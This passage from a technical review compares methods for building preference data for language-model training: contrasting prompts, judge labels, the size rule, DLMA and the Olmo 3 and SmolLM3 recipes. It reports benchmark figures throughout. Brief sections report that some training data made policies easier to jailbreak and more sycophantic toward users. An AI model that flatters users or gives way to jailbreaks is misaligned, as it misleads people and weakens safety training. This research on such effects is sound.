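Two model sizes are too few to locate the point at which a judge becomes good enough, or to extend a trend reliably. By GPT-4's figures, RLAIF and RLCD were about level on helpfulness at 30B, but RLAIF might have caught up at 13B or 20B. The point at which RLAIF catches up also seems to depend on the task, since at 30B it did better on outlines while RLCD still did better on harmlessness.

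The results at 7B and 30B do not carry over to current models of those sizes. The judges were base models from early 2023 with no training in following instructions, and they answered without examples or written reasoning. A modern 8B model trained to compare responses may well be a better judge than LLaMA-30B was. The experiment suggests that judge-free labels are clearly better when the judge is close to guessing, and that this advantage can disappear while the judge is still far from perfect.

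Yang and colleagues acknowledge that different prompts could change the results for either method. They tested only English, trained no policy larger than 7B, and did not try DPO.

### Later comparisons

*Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation* used RLCD and RLAIF to train 7B and 13B Llama 2 models that had already learned to follow instructions from the Alpaca dataset. The paper mainly tests a third method, DLMA, so it compares RLCD and RLAIF only indirectly.

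One measure is a separate model's score for how harmful the responses are, where lower is better. On the prompts of PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, RLAIF scored 6.12 and RLCD 3.32 at 7B. At 13B, they scored 5.13 and −0.14, so RLCD's lead grew from 2.80 to 5.27 points. On Anthropic's harmlessness prompts, RLCD's lead was about 4.4 points at both sizes.

GPT-4's verdicts suggest instead that RLCD's lead over RLAIF shrank between 7B and 13B. On Anthropic's harmlessness prompts, DLMA's share of wins minus losses at 7B was 38 points against RLAIF and 14 against RLCD, which implies a 24-point lead for RLCD. At 13B, the margins were 38 and 29, which implies a 9-point lead. On Anthropic's helpfulness prompts, the implied lead fell from 16 points to 8. Contrasting prompts therefore still looked better at 13B, but the two evaluators' results differ on whether the lead was shrinking.

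*Curriculum-RLAIF* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the most useful later comparison. It uses Yang and colleagues' code and contrasting prompts with newer models of 2B, 8B and 32B parameters. The judge was always Llama 3.3 70B. GPT-4o compared each trained policy with its starting model on 1,000 prompts, and the table gives the average win rate over five training runs.

| Starting model | Labels | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Summaries |
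|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | Judge, simple procedure | 79% | 85% | 75% |
| | Contrasting prompts | 83% | 87% | 77% |
| | Judge, careful procedure | 83% | 86% | 80% |
| Llama 3 8B | Judge, simple procedure | 83% | 87% | 79% |
| | Contrasting prompts | 85% | 88% | 81% |
| | Judge, careful procedure | 88% | 90% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Judge, simple procedure | 88% | 89% | 86% |
| | Contrasting prompts | 89% | 92% | 87% |
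| | Judge, careful procedure | 91% | 93% | 90% |

The simple procedure follows the RLAIF runs of Yang and colleagues. The careful procedure follows Lee and colleagues, with the judge writing out its reasoning and evaluating each pair in both orders. Contrasting prompts beat the simple procedure in all nine cases, but beat the careful procedure in only one and tied in another. Whether the same 70B judge did better or worse than contrasting prompts could therefore depend on how the researchers used it. RLAIF might have done better in the 2023 experiment if its judge had used the careful procedure, although a base 7B model might have gained little from writing out its reasoning.

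The differences between methods are small. Most are about as large as the variation between runs, which was one to four points. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the largest gap between the careful judge and contrasting prompts corresponds to a head-to-head win rate of about 57%.

Because the judge stayed the same, this experiment also shows the effect of scaling only the generator and policy. The careful judge's lead on summaries was three points at 2B, four at 8B and three at 32B, with no clear trend on the other tasks. This makes it somewhat more likely that most of RLAIF's gain in 2023 came from the judge's improvement rather than the generator's growth. The evidence is not conclusive, because the models and judging procedure differ from those used in 2023.

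Larger generators followed the prompts more reliably. Lin and colleagues had GPT-4o compare responses to the positive and negative prompts with responses to the plain prompt. GPT-4o reversed the assumed order in 11–15% of pairs at 2B, 4–9% at 8B and 1–3% at 32B. The constructed labels at 32B must have been very accurate, since the positive and negative responses should differ even more from each other, but they did not produce a better policy than the careful judge's labels did.

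Lin and colleagues conclude that easy, clean pairs alone are not enough. Their method combines pairs from contrasting prompts, pairs that set a prompted response against a plain one, and judge-labelled pairs, and trains the reward model on them from easiest to hardest. The resulting policies won 88–97% of comparisons with their starting models, in every case more than policies trained with either kind of label alone.

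The order of the stages seems to matter more than the mixture. With the stages in random order, the same data gave Qwen2.5 32B win rates of 90%, 91% and 88% on the three tasks, almost the same as contrasting prompts alone. Easy pairs were probably not the only problem, since adding harder ones made little difference.

Neither of these later experiments repeats the 2023 size comparison, which increased the size of the judge but not the policy. No one seems to have published a repeat using models from 2025 or 2026.

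## Size-based labels against a GPT-4o judge

The strongest judge in the comparisons so far was Llama 3.3 70B. Geng and colleagues tested the size rule against GPT-4o, first comparing two whole datasets and then having GPT-4o relabel one set of pairs. They also asked how a policy can improve by learning from responses no better than its own.

### The delta learning hypothesis

A model that learns by imitation seldom gets better than the text it imitates. The delta learning hypothesis holds that preference training can get past this limit, because the policy learns from the difference (the "delta") between two responses. Let $\mu(x,y)$ be the quality of response $y$ to prompt $x$. The hypothesis states that there are natural preference pairs with $\mu(x,y_c) > \mu(x,y_r)$ for which two conditions hold:

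1. The chosen response is no better than what the policy already writes, so fine-tuning on it does not help and may do harm.
2. Preference training on the pair still improves the policy beyond the level of the chosen response.

The hypothesis is only that such pairs exist, not that every pair with a positive gap will work. Geng and colleagues found some positive-gap pairs that did not.

The idea came from a pilot experiment with UltraFeedback, a dataset of responses scored by GPT-4. Geng and colleagues removed every response from a model about as strong as Llama 3.2 3B or stronger, then trained Llama 3.1 8B on the rest. Fine-tuning on the chosen responses lowered the model's average on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on pairs of chosen and rejected responses raised it to 64.5. GPT-4 supplied the labels, so the pilot tested training on weak responses but not labeling without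 a judge.

In the next experiment, Geng and colleagues asked Llama 3.2 3B for responses with an exact number of bold section headings. They treated more headings as better and checked the counts with a program, so the labels could not be wrong. They then trained the same model on about 16,000 examples.

| Training | Chosen response | Rejected response | Headings per response afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
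| None | – | – | 5.9 |
| Fine-tuning | 3 headings | – | 4.4 |
| DPO | 3 headings | 2 headings | 81.1 |
| DPO | 2 headings | 3 headings | 1.1 |
| DPO | 3 headings | 3 headings | 6.1 |

Training the model to imitate responses with three headings reduced its number of headings towards three. Training it with DPO to prefer three headings to two raised the number far above any in the data, and this effect disappeared when both responses had the same number of headings. The DPO-trained model was useless for writing, and in one example it made almost every word a heading. DPO had taught it to add headings without teaching it when to stop, and could presumably do the same with any feature that happens to be more common in the preferred responses.

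The other control concerned general quality. In the experiment described earlier, training Llama 3.1 8B to prefer its own answers to those of Llama 3.2 3B raised its average from 63.9 to 64.3. Reversing the labels lowered the average to 63.2, and fine-tuning the model on its own answers lowered it to 62.7. The direction of the labels therefore seems to matter, but the scores for the original and reversed labels differ by only 1.1 points, and Geng and colleagues give no estimate of the variation between runs.

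### Two datasets compared

The main experiment starts from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, the 8B model of the Tülu 3 recipe after supervised fine-tuning and before preference training. In the original recipe, a pool of strong models, some with more than 70B parameters, answers the prompts. GPT-4o scores the answers, at a cost of about $10,000. The highest-scoring answer becomes the chosen response, and a lower-scoring one becomes the rejected response. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts and the starting model but replaced all the responses with pairs from two small models and labelled each pair by model size.

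The table gives averages over 11 benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, coding, reasoning, truthfulness and instruction following. The third column shows how the model that wrote the chosen responses scored on the same benchmarks.

| Preference data | Labels | Chosen generator's average | Policy's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Tülu-3-8B-SFT) | – | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | Size rule | 45.8 | 59.3 |
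| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | Size rule | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | Size rule | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Tülu 3 data | GPT-4o | Many models | 63.0 |

Training on the best size-rule dataset worked as well as training on the GPT-4o data, although GPT-4o rated its chosen responses lower. They averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 4.44 for the chosen responses in the Tülu 3 data. Even pairs from Qwen 1.5B and 0.5B helped, although the 1.5B model, which generated the chosen responses, scored 11 points below the policy.

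The 0.4-point lead should count as a tie. Nearly all of it comes from AlpacaEval 2, where the size-rule policy scored 36.1 and the Tülu 3 policy 32.8. Their averages on the other ten benchmarks are practically identical. The 63.4 is also the best of five training runs with different random seeds. The Tülu 3 developers selected their model in a similar way, so the comparison is fair in that respect, but both scores are probably somewhat higher than a typical run would get.

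The result also held when training started from OLMo-2-7B-SFT, which belongs to a separate family of open models. Its score rose from 50.0 to 55.0 with the Qwen pairs and to 54.8 with its own judged preference data. Replacing DPO with SimPO, a related method that needs no reference policy, raised Tülu-3-8B-SFT's score to 62.4.

This comparison is weak evidence about the labels themselves, because the two datasets differ in where the responses came from, how many models were used, how good the chosen responses were and how the developers assigned the labels. Worse labels on better responses could have produced the same tie.

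### The same pairs relabelled

To isolate the effect of the labels, Geng and colleagues had GPT-4o score both responses in each pair of their best dataset, Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B, and relabelled the pairs accordingly. As noted earlier, the new labels agreed with the size rule on 80.5% of pairs. The policy trained on GPT-4o's labels averaged 62.9, against 63.4 for the one trained on the size rule, so changing almost a fifth of the labels made hardly any difference to the average.

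Scores on individual benchmarks differed more than the average did. The policy trained on GPT-4o's labels scored higher on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common misconceptions (62.4 against 57.7), and on following precise instructions (79.5 against 78.6), but lower on the MATH benchmark (40.6 against 42.6). Geng and colleagues describe the two policies as comparable except on AlpacaEval 2, where the GPT-4o policy did worse. That benchmark probably accounts for its whole deficit in the average. Without it, GPT-4o's labels might have come out level or slightly ahead.

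Geng and colleagues think length probably explains the AlpacaEval 2 result. The policy trained on GPT-4o's labels wrote about 200 characters more per answer, which may reflect the judge's length bias, and the benchmark's length correction did not reward the extra text. The data fit this explanation, since the larger model's responses in the Qwen pairs averaged 709 tokens and the smaller model's 777, perhaps because the smaller model sometimes repeated itself until it reached the length limit. The size rule therefore did not generally push the policy towards longer answers. Geng and colleagues did not test the explanation directly, for example by relabelling with a judge corrected for length bias.

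The benchmarks limit what the experiment can detect. Most check whether an answer is correct or follows an instruction. Only AlpacaEval 2 compares open-ended answers, and it uses a model to judge them. No people compared the two policies. If GPT-4o's labels had made the policy clearer or more pleasant to use, the average score would barely have reflected it.

### How wide the gap has to be

Geng and colleagues built 21 datasets from 100,000 prompts, one for each pairing of seven Qwen 2.5 models between 0.5B and 72B, and always labelled the larger model's response as preferred. To measure the quality gap, they had GPT-4o score 10,000 responses from each model on a scale from 1 to 5. The trained policies improved as the average gap widened to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. The Tülu 3 data and the pairs from Qwen 3B and 1.5B both have gaps above that point, which helps explain why they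 performed equally well.

The threshold comes from one policy and one set of prompts, and it is measured in GPT-4o scores. Checking a new pair of generators against it would therefore still require a judge, but only for a sample of responses.

Two datasets made the policy worse than before training. In both, the 72B model wrote the chosen responses, and the 32B or the 14B model wrote the rejected ones. The probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses both fell during training. Geng and colleagues suspect that this is especially harmful when both responses are much better than the policy's own, because DPO then makes good behaviour less likely. This can't be a complete explanation, because pairing 32B with 14B also uses two models much stronger than the policy, and it did not make the policy worse than before training. If lowering the probability of good text caused the damage, correct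 labels might not have prevented it.

The quality of the chosen responses mattered up to roughly the policy's own level. Responses from the 1.5B model, which is much weaker than the policy, led to smaller gains than the gap alone would predict. Once the chosen generator was about as good as the policy, stronger generators added little. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* calls it unreasonable to expect a policy to write much better responses than the chosen ones. The conflict noted earlier may be smaller than it looks, since the policy that learned from Qwen 3B averaged only six points more than Qwen 3B itself, which may not count as "much better".

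### Why GPT-4o added so little

Under the noise model described earlier, very different error rates could produce an agreement of 80.5%. If GPT-4o never made a mistake, the size rule would be right on 80.5% of the pairs. If the larger model's responses were better by $1.5s$ on average and GPT-4o's noise were about $0.7s$, the two sources would also agree on 80.5%, but the size rule would be right on 86% of the pairs and GPT-4o on 87%. In the second case, GPT-4o corrects about as many of the size rule's labels as it makes wrong, so the policies should nearly tie, as they do.

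Better labels might have changed little even in the first case. By the sample-size rule from *Provably Robust DPO*, about 265,000 pairs labelled with 80.5% accuracy are only as useful as roughly 99,000 pairs with perfect labels. But Geng and colleagues usually got slightly better results by training on part of their dataset than on all of it, so they already had more pairs than the policy could use. A laboratory with only 5,000 prompts might benefit more from relabelling.

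These results qualify the claim that a strong judge removes the advantage of judge-free labels. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, constructed labels beat a 7B judge's labels on the same pairs by a wide margin. That margin disappears against GPT-4o, as the claim predicts. But constructed labels did no worse than GPT-4o's, although they had lost to a 30B judge's on story outlines. The gap between the responses may explain the difference. When it is wide, a strong judge mostly agrees with the constructed labels, and it improves on them only if its corrections outweigh its biases.

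The two experiments cannot settle whether GPT-4o's labels are better than size-based ones, because they differ in the kind of pair, the training method and the evaluation. Geng and colleagues also relabelled only their best dataset. A judge could help more on pairs with a gap well below 0.55, but nobody appears to have tested GPT-4o's labels on those.

### A theorem for linear models

Geng and colleagues prove a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression, a simple model that sorts inputs into two classes by weighing their features. The student, which is the model being trained, corresponds to the policy. Two teachers label every input. Training makes the student more likely to give the stronger teacher's label and less likely to give the weaker teacher's, without checking whether either label is correct. Each model's accuracy depends only on the angle between its weights and the true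 weights.

On average, each step moves the student's weights in the direction of the stronger teacher's weights minus the weaker teacher's. The student improves if

$$\kappa = (\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2) \;-\; \alpha_0\,\langle u_0, u_\Delta\rangle \;>\; 0$$

Here $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ are the cosines of the angles that the student, the stronger teacher and the weaker teacher make with the truth, so a higher value means a more accurate model. The vector $u_0$ is the student's error, the part of its weights at right angles to the truth, and $u_\Delta$ is the same part of the difference between the teachers' weights. The angle brackets denote the inner product, which measures how far the two vectors point in the same direction. All weight vectors are first scaled to length one.

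The first term is the useful signal. It depends on the gap between the teachers, not on how good either one is, so two teachers can improve a student that is better than both. The second term does harm when the stronger teacher shares more of the student's errors than the weaker one does. Errors that both teachers make equally cancel out.

In a model with many features, randomly drawn errors are almost at right angles to each other, so the second term is close to zero. If the student is right 80% of the time and the teachers 70% and 60%, at least 90% of randomly drawn teacher pairs satisfy the condition when the model has more than 2,000 features. Training also has to stop before the student learns the teachers' errors along with the signal.

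The same pair of teachers provides less useful signal as the student gets better, because the factor $1-\alpha_0^2$ shrinks. This factor is about 14 times smaller for a student that is right 95% of the time than for one that is right 80% of the time.

The assumption of random errors is the one that fits real language models least well. Models trained on similar text make similar mistakes, and a larger model may have more of some undesirable trait than a smaller one. For that trait, the difference between the teachers points the wrong way, regardless of their overall quality.

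### Easier to jailbreak

Resistance to jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training) seems to be such a case. Geng and colleagues tested their policies on three benchmarks of plainly unsafe requests and three of jailbreaks. The scores are averages, and higher scores are safer. The last column gives the larger generator's resistance to jailbreaks minus the smaller generator's.

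| Preference data | Refusal of unsafe requests | Resistance to jailbreaks | Difference between generators |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Tülu-3-8B-SFT) | 96.2 | 90.1 | – |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 96.1 | 89.2 | +4.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 96.5 | 82.0 | +6.1 |
| Tülu 3 data | 95.6 | 79.1 | – |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 96.3 | 74.7 | −13.5 |

The dataset that gave the best average on the general benchmarks also produced the policy that was easiest to jailbreak. Geng and colleagues attribute this to the models that generated the responses. Qwen 3B resisted 57.6% of jailbreaks and Qwen 1.5B resisted 71.1%, so labeling by size favored the model that was worse at resisting them.

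That explains only part of the damage. Resistance also fell by 11 points with the GPT-4o data and by eight points with the Llama pairs, even though the larger Llama model was the more resistant of the two. Geng and colleagues suspect that the Tülu 3 prompts, which all four datasets share, bring out few useful differences in safety. They report no safety scores for the version that GPT-4o relabelled, so it is unclear whether a judge would have caught the problem. A judge scoring general quality might not have, because a response to an ordinary request shows little about how the model that wrote it handles a jailbreak. Running a safety benchmark on both generators before creating any pairs would be cheaper than using a judge.

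### Results from other groups

*Decomposing the Delta* (Lee, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a study from the bank Capital One, tested the size rule on models that write out long chains of reasoning. Nemotron-8B, an NVIDIA reasoning model, was trained on mathematics problems using two preference datasets. One paired correct solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, with incorrect solutions by the same model, and a checker supplied most of the labels. The other paired solutions by s1-7B, labelled as preferred, with solutions by s1-3B, without checking whether any were correct. DPO on either dataset improved Nemotron-8B by a similar amount. Fine-tuning it on the s1-7B solutions made it worse, as the hypothesis would predict.

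They then kept s1-3B as the source of the rejected responses and used increasingly strong models, up to 49B, for the chosen ones. Results on mathematics barely changed, but results on science and coding, which the training data did not cover, kept improving. A wide gap may therefore help more than the plateau at 0.55 suggests, at least on tasks outside the training data.

Lee and colleagues at Capital One also used solutions from a single model to compare pairs in which the chosen response was right or wrong and the rejected one was right or wrong. All four combinations improved on the baseline of about 71.1% in mathematics, scoring between 71.9% and 73.0%, so even preferring wrong solutions to right ones helped. They conclude that much of the signal lies in how well a solution reasons, not in whether its answer is right. But if reversed labels also help, part of the gain from DPO on such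 data may have nothing to do with the labels, and a tie between two sources of labels would be weaker evidence that both are good. In the general-quality control of Geng and colleagues, however, reversing the labels lowered the score.

The main challenge to the size rule comes from *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, which retested it on policies of up to 8B parameters. It started from a preference dataset made for OLMo2-1B-SFT, in which a judge had ranked responses from many models. It kept the prompts and regenerated the responses with one pair of models at a time. Training OLMo2-1B-SFT on the judged dataset raised its average score on four benchmarks by 4.80 points, while the size-rule datasets lowered it by 0.14 points on average. Six other policies also did better with the judged data, and half of them got worse than before training when they were trained to prefer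 Qwen3 4B's responses over Qwen3 0.6B's.

The paper blames markers that reveal which model wrote a response. If the larger model shows some feature in a share $p_c$ of its responses and the smaller one in a share $p_r$, a classifier that looks only at that feature identifies the chosen response with accuracy

$$\text{Acc} = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,|p_c - p_r|$$

If the larger model uses bullet points in 70% of its responses and the smaller one in 30%, a classifier using only bullet points can pick out the larger model's response with 70% accuracy, and more data will not lower that figure. In the pairs from Qwen3 and Gemma 2, the chosen response was the longer one more than 80% of the time. The OLMo 2 pairs had no such length difference, but formatting still distinguished chosen from rejected responses on mathematics problems. For one pair of generators, a classifier using only features such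 as bold text and hash signs separated the two perfectly.

Relabelling by a judge weakens these markers. If GPT-4o agrees with the size rule on 80.5% of pairs and ignores bullet points, the 40-point difference in the example shrinks to 24 points, and the classifier's accuracy drops to 62%. A developer therefore has a reason to use a judge even when the size rule is mostly right, but relabelling brought no visible benefit in Geng and colleagues' test.

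Mixing generators also weakens the markers and requires no judge. The paper sorted nine models into three tiers by their benchmark scores and always chose the response from the higher tier. The average gain rose from 0.55 points with single pairs to 1.45 with mixed generators for Qwen2-1.5B, and from 0.82 to 2.00 for Gemma 2 2B. One of the four policies tested did not benefit, and the judged dataset still performed much better.

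The size rule matched a judged dataset in Geng and colleagues' study but not in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, most likely because its success depends heavily on which two models supply the responses. Geng and colleagues got their best result from Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B, which is not among the single pairs in *Exploring the Limits*, and the pairs used there may contain stronger markers. *Exploring the Limits* also chose its training settings on separate benchmarks, whereas Geng and colleagues appear to have used the benchmarks they report. That choice, together with taking the best of five seeds, could have inflated their result by about a point, but it is unlikely to explain the whole gain of six points. The judge may account for little of the judged dataset's advantage in *Exploring the Limits*, because that comparison changes the responses as well as the labels.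 Of these comparisons, only the relabelling test changes just the labels.

### Use in released models

Developers adopted large-over-small pairs quickly. Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* (2025) describes a 3B model that can answer directly or after written reasoning. For direct answers, the developers used the Tülu 3 preference data, which GPT-4o had labeled. Few datasets with written reasoning existed, so for that mode they generated their own pairs, labeling the Qwen3-32B response as preferred over the Qwen3-0.6B response. They trained the model with Anchored Preference Optimization, a variant of DPO that they found more stable.

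Performance improved in mathematics, science, coding, chat and several other areas. Since Hugging Face trained on both kinds of data and reports no run with judged labels on the Qwen3 pairs, the release shows that the size rule is practical but not that it matches a judge. The larger generator is more than 50 times the size of the smaller one, a far bigger gap than in Geng and colleagues' best pair. Pairs from the same two models also made policies more likely to agree with their users in the sycophancy experiments mentioned earlier.

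Geng and Lambert (2026), in *Research in the Wild*, a talk on taking the method from research into practice, say that SmolLM3 "converged to a similar preference data setup" to the one in Olmo 3, which also mixes size-rule and judged pairs. They also describe problems that the original experiments had not revealed. Some models introduced themselves as ChatGPT, DeepSeek or Qwen. Some scored better on hallucination tests but seemed to hallucinate more in use, and length bias also caused trouble. The starting checkpoint mattered too, since a fine-tuned model that was worse than another before DPO could end up much better after it. The best preference dataset for one checkpoint may therefore not be the best for another, and Geng and colleagues used only one checkpoint when they compared the size rule with GPT-4o's labels on the same pairs.

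## Using a judge to check or correct constructed labels

When Yang and colleagues let a 7B judge overrule constructed labels, the policies got worse. A model can also check constructed pairs without reversing their labels, by discarding pairs, weighting each pair in training, or supplying different pairs for the same dataset. This helps only if the model detects something about the responses that can't be inferred from their origin.

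| Method | What the checking model reads | What it can change | Result against construction alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALMoST's second filter | Each response separately | Drops the pair | Reward model 1.9 points more accurate |
| Selection by gap (Capital One) | Each solution separately | Drops the pair | 5,000 selected pairs match or beat all 16,500 |
| DLMA's score | Both responses, under both contrasting prompts | How strongly the pair counts | 13 points more wins than losses |
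| Olmo 3's mixture | Responses from a pool of other models | Adds new pairs | Mixture beats size-rule pairs alone |

### Discarding disputed pairs

The second ALMoST filter drops a pair when the Stack Exchange reward model's scores contradict the assumed ranking. Kim and colleagues trained that model on 20,000 pairs of answers that people wrote and rated, so the filter can catch errors that all the LLaMA set-ups share.

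The filter raised the final reward model's agreement with human choices by 1.9 points, putting it slightly above the Stack Exchange model alone. Each source seems to have contributed something the other lacked. But the gains are small, Kim and colleagues give no margins of error, and they measured the filter's effect on the reward model, not on a trained policy. The run without the filter still used the fixed rules about length and keywords, so it does not represent the raw ranking.

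A judge that is too noisy to relabel pairs can still be useful for filtering them. In the earlier noise model with $d = 1.5s$ and $e = s$, relabelling lowers label accuracy from 86% to 82%. If the developer instead drops the 23 pairs in every 100 on which the judge disagrees with the constructed label, about 94% of the remaining labels are right. Under the sample-size rule from *Provably Robust DPO*, the original 100 pairs are as useful as about 51 correctly labelled pairs, and the remaining 77 are as useful as about 60. Filtering helps less if the judge makes the same errors as the construction method. For example, if both favour long answers, the filter keeps pairs in which a long, poor answer is labelled better than a short, good one.

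Lee and colleagues at Capital One used a judge to find the pairs with the widest quality gaps. For 16,500 mathematics problems, they labelled solutions by s1-32B as better than solutions by s1-3B. GPT-OSS-120b, an open model from OpenAI, then rated each solution from 1 to 5 on five qualities, such as whether the arithmetic was right and whether each step followed from the last. The researchers averaged five ratings for each quality and trained Nemotron-8B on the pairs with the largest gap in one quality.

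The policy did as well or better with 5,000 selected pairs as with the full set. Even 1,000 pairs raised accuracy by up to 2 points on the easier mathematics benchmarks and 2.3 points on the harder ones. The most reliable criterion was whether the steps followed from one another. The two generators already differed by 2 points on average on this criterion, so the judge helped by identifying the pairs with the largest difference.

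Some of the advantage over the full set may come simply from training on fewer pairs. Geng and colleagues also got slightly better results from part of their data than from all of it, without using a judge to choose the part. A random set of 5,000 pairs is therefore a fairer comparison than all 16,500. The method reduces the amount of training but not of judging, because the judge has to read all 33,000 solutions to select the pairs.

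### Scoring a pair with the prompts that made it

DLMA, the method that *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation* introduces, needs no second model. The generator scores its own pairs, but it does not answer a question about which response is better. The procedure is as follows:

1. Generate one response from the positive prompt, $y_c$, and one from the negative prompt, $y_r$, as in RLCD.
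2. Compute the probability that the generator gives to each response under each prompt, which makes four values per pair.
3. Combine them into a score:

$$R = \log\frac{\pi(y_c\mid p_+)}{\pi(y_c\mid p_-)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_r\mid p_+)}{\pi(y_r\mid p_-)}$$

4. Limit the score to the range from −40 to 40 and train the policy with a modified DPO loss.

The score is high when the positive prompt makes the chosen response much more likely and the rejected response less likely. If the first logarithm is 20 and the second is −5, the score is 25. This method assumes that single words reflect the prompt, so that a word that makes the response safer, for example, should be more probable under the prompt that asks for safety. Because the logarithms add up over the whole response, longer responses can produce larger scores, and the limit of 40 keeps those scores from growing too large.

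The modified loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(\Delta_\theta - \beta_1 R\big)\big]$$

where $\Delta_\theta$ is the difference inside the ordinary DPO loss, $R$ is the limited score and $\beta_1$ is 0.2. Training pushes a pair with weight $\sigma(\beta_1 R - \Delta_\theta)$. At the start, $\Delta_\theta$ is zero and ordinary DPO gives every pair a weight of 0.5. DLMA gives a pair with a score of 30 a weight of almost 1, and a pair with a score of −10 a weight of 0.12. A low score therefore weakens a doubtful label but never reverses it.

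Most scores were above zero, but this is weak evidence that the labels were right. Text sampled from a prompt is, on average, more probable under that prompt than under another, so the average score before the limit is

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = \mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi(\cdot\mid p_+)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid p_-)\big] + \mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi(\cdot\mid p_-)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid p_+)\big]$$

which cannot be negative. It would be positive even if the two prompts changed only the politeness of the response. A marker that the prompts introduce by accident therefore raises the score just as a real improvement does.

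The size of the score is more informative than its sign. On prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, GPT-4 preferred the response from the positive prompt in 35% of pairs with scores between 0 and 10, and in 80% of pairs with scores above 30. GPT-4's preferences also followed the score when both responses came from the same prompt, so the score could not simply be repeating a constructed label. The generator's probabilities therefore contain information that the label lacks.

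The next table compares how well the score and an ordinary judge, which reads both responses and picks the better one, agree with human labels. It covers pairs that Llama 2 wrote from contrasting prompts and the original PKU-SafeRLHF pairs.

| Method and model | Own contrasting pairs | Original dataset pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Judge, Llama 2 7B | 56.8% | 52.2% |
| Judge, Llama 2 13B | 60.6% | 53.9% |
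| Judge, Llama 2 70B | 66.2% | 62.3% |
| Judge, GPT-4 | 87.4% | 85.2% |
| Score, Llama 2 7B | 79.4% | 51.0% |
| Score, Llama 2 13B | 80.4% | 53.6% |

On the model's own pairs, the 7B score was more accurate than a 70B judge. Much of that accuracy probably comes from the constructed label, since the score usually has the same sign as the label. The comparison does not include the accuracy of the label alone. On text from other sources, the score was close to guessing, so it is a poor choice for checking size-rule pairs, in which two different models write the responses.

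DLMA beat both RLAIF and RLCD at 7B and 13B. The figures below are DLMA's win rate minus its loss rate, in percentage points, as judged by GPT-4 on 2,000 prompts per dataset.

| DLMA compared with | PKU-SafeRLHF | Anthropic harmlessness | Anthropic helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF, 7B | 48 | 38 | 34 |
| RLAIF, 13B | 44 | 38 | 29 |
| RLCD, 7B | 18 | 14 | 18 |
| RLCD, 13B | 19 | 29 | 21 |

These margins could reflect the training algorithm as well as the score, because the RLAIF and RLCD policies used PPO and DLMA used a form of DPO. A further test on PKU-SafeRLHF isolates the score by comparing full DLMA with a 7B policy trained on the same kind of pairs without it. Full DLMA won 30% of comparisons and lost 17%, with the rest tied. That 13-point margin is well outside the sampling error of about 3 points, although it comes from one dataset and apparently one training run. The results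 table in the DLMA paper gives 13 points for this test and 27 for replacing DPO with PPO, but the paper's text reverses the two figures.

Contrasting prompts contributed more than the score did. The full method won by 29 points against a version that generated both responses from the same prompt and used the score to choose the preferred one.

### Mixing size-rule pairs with judged pairs

*Olmo 3* describes one preference dataset built with the size rule alone and another that adds judged pairs. The first was for a reasoning model. Few open models wrote out their reasoning at the time, so the developers lacked a varied pool of responses for a judge to choose from. They paired responses from Qwen3 32B with responses from Qwen3 0.6B instead. Training a 7B development model on these pairs raised its average over ten benchmarks from 70.3 to 72.9, though its score for following precise instructions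 fell from 79.7 to 75.2. Fine-tuning the development model on the 32B model's responses alone instead lowered the average to 64.5.

The second dataset was for a model that answers directly. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, it contains 125,000 size-rule pairs, 125,000 pairs that GPT-4.1 selected from the responses of 23 open models, and 10,000 multi-turn conversations. GPT-4.1 did not relabel the size-rule pairs, so any wrong labels among them stayed in the data.

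The Olmo developers first updated the recipe of their previous model, OLMo 2, by replacing GPT-4o with GPT-4.1 as the judge and using newer generators. Results with the new data were no better than with the OLMo 2 preference data, and sometimes worse. The developers suspect that most of the new generators were so capable that the chosen and rejected responses hardly differed. In the noise model, this corresponds to a smaller spread $s$, which makes the pairs harder to judge and can cancel the benefit of the new judge's lower noise.

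The developers then deliberately widened the quality gap between chosen and rejected responses. They included responses from weaker models in every set and used the worst response in the set as the rejected one. For example, if a judge correctly ranks four responses whose quality follows a normal distribution, pairing the best with a random one of the others gives an average gap of 1.4 standard deviations, while pairing it with the worst gives 2.1. The new pairs clearly outperformed the OLMo 2 data. Adding weaker models brought part of the size rule into the judged pairs, though GPT-4.1 still chose the winner.

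*Olmo 3* reports that training on both kinds of pair worked better than training on either kind alone, and that each kind improved different benchmarks. This result compares the combination directly with construction alone, but it does not show that the judging caused the improvement. The judged pairs also added many more generators, which can help even without a judge.

Mixing constructed and judged pairs dilutes the markers that reveal which model wrote a response. In the earlier example, bullet points alone identify the chosen response 70% of the time. If they appear equally often in the chosen and rejected responses of the judged pairs, an equal mixture lowers that figure to 60%. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* points out that this works only if the generators vary within each kind of prompt. If all the mathematics pairs came from the same two models, the policy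 could still learn those models' formatting habits on mathematics. Olmo 3 avoids the most obvious version of this problem by drawing the prompts for both kinds of pair from one pool.

Developers can look for such markers during training, since a policy that learns its preference data unusually well without improving elsewhere has probably learned a shortcut. In *Exploring the Limits*, policies trained on data from a single pair of generators ranked the chosen response above the rejected one about 27 points more often than policies trained on judged data from many models, but their benchmark scores improved less.

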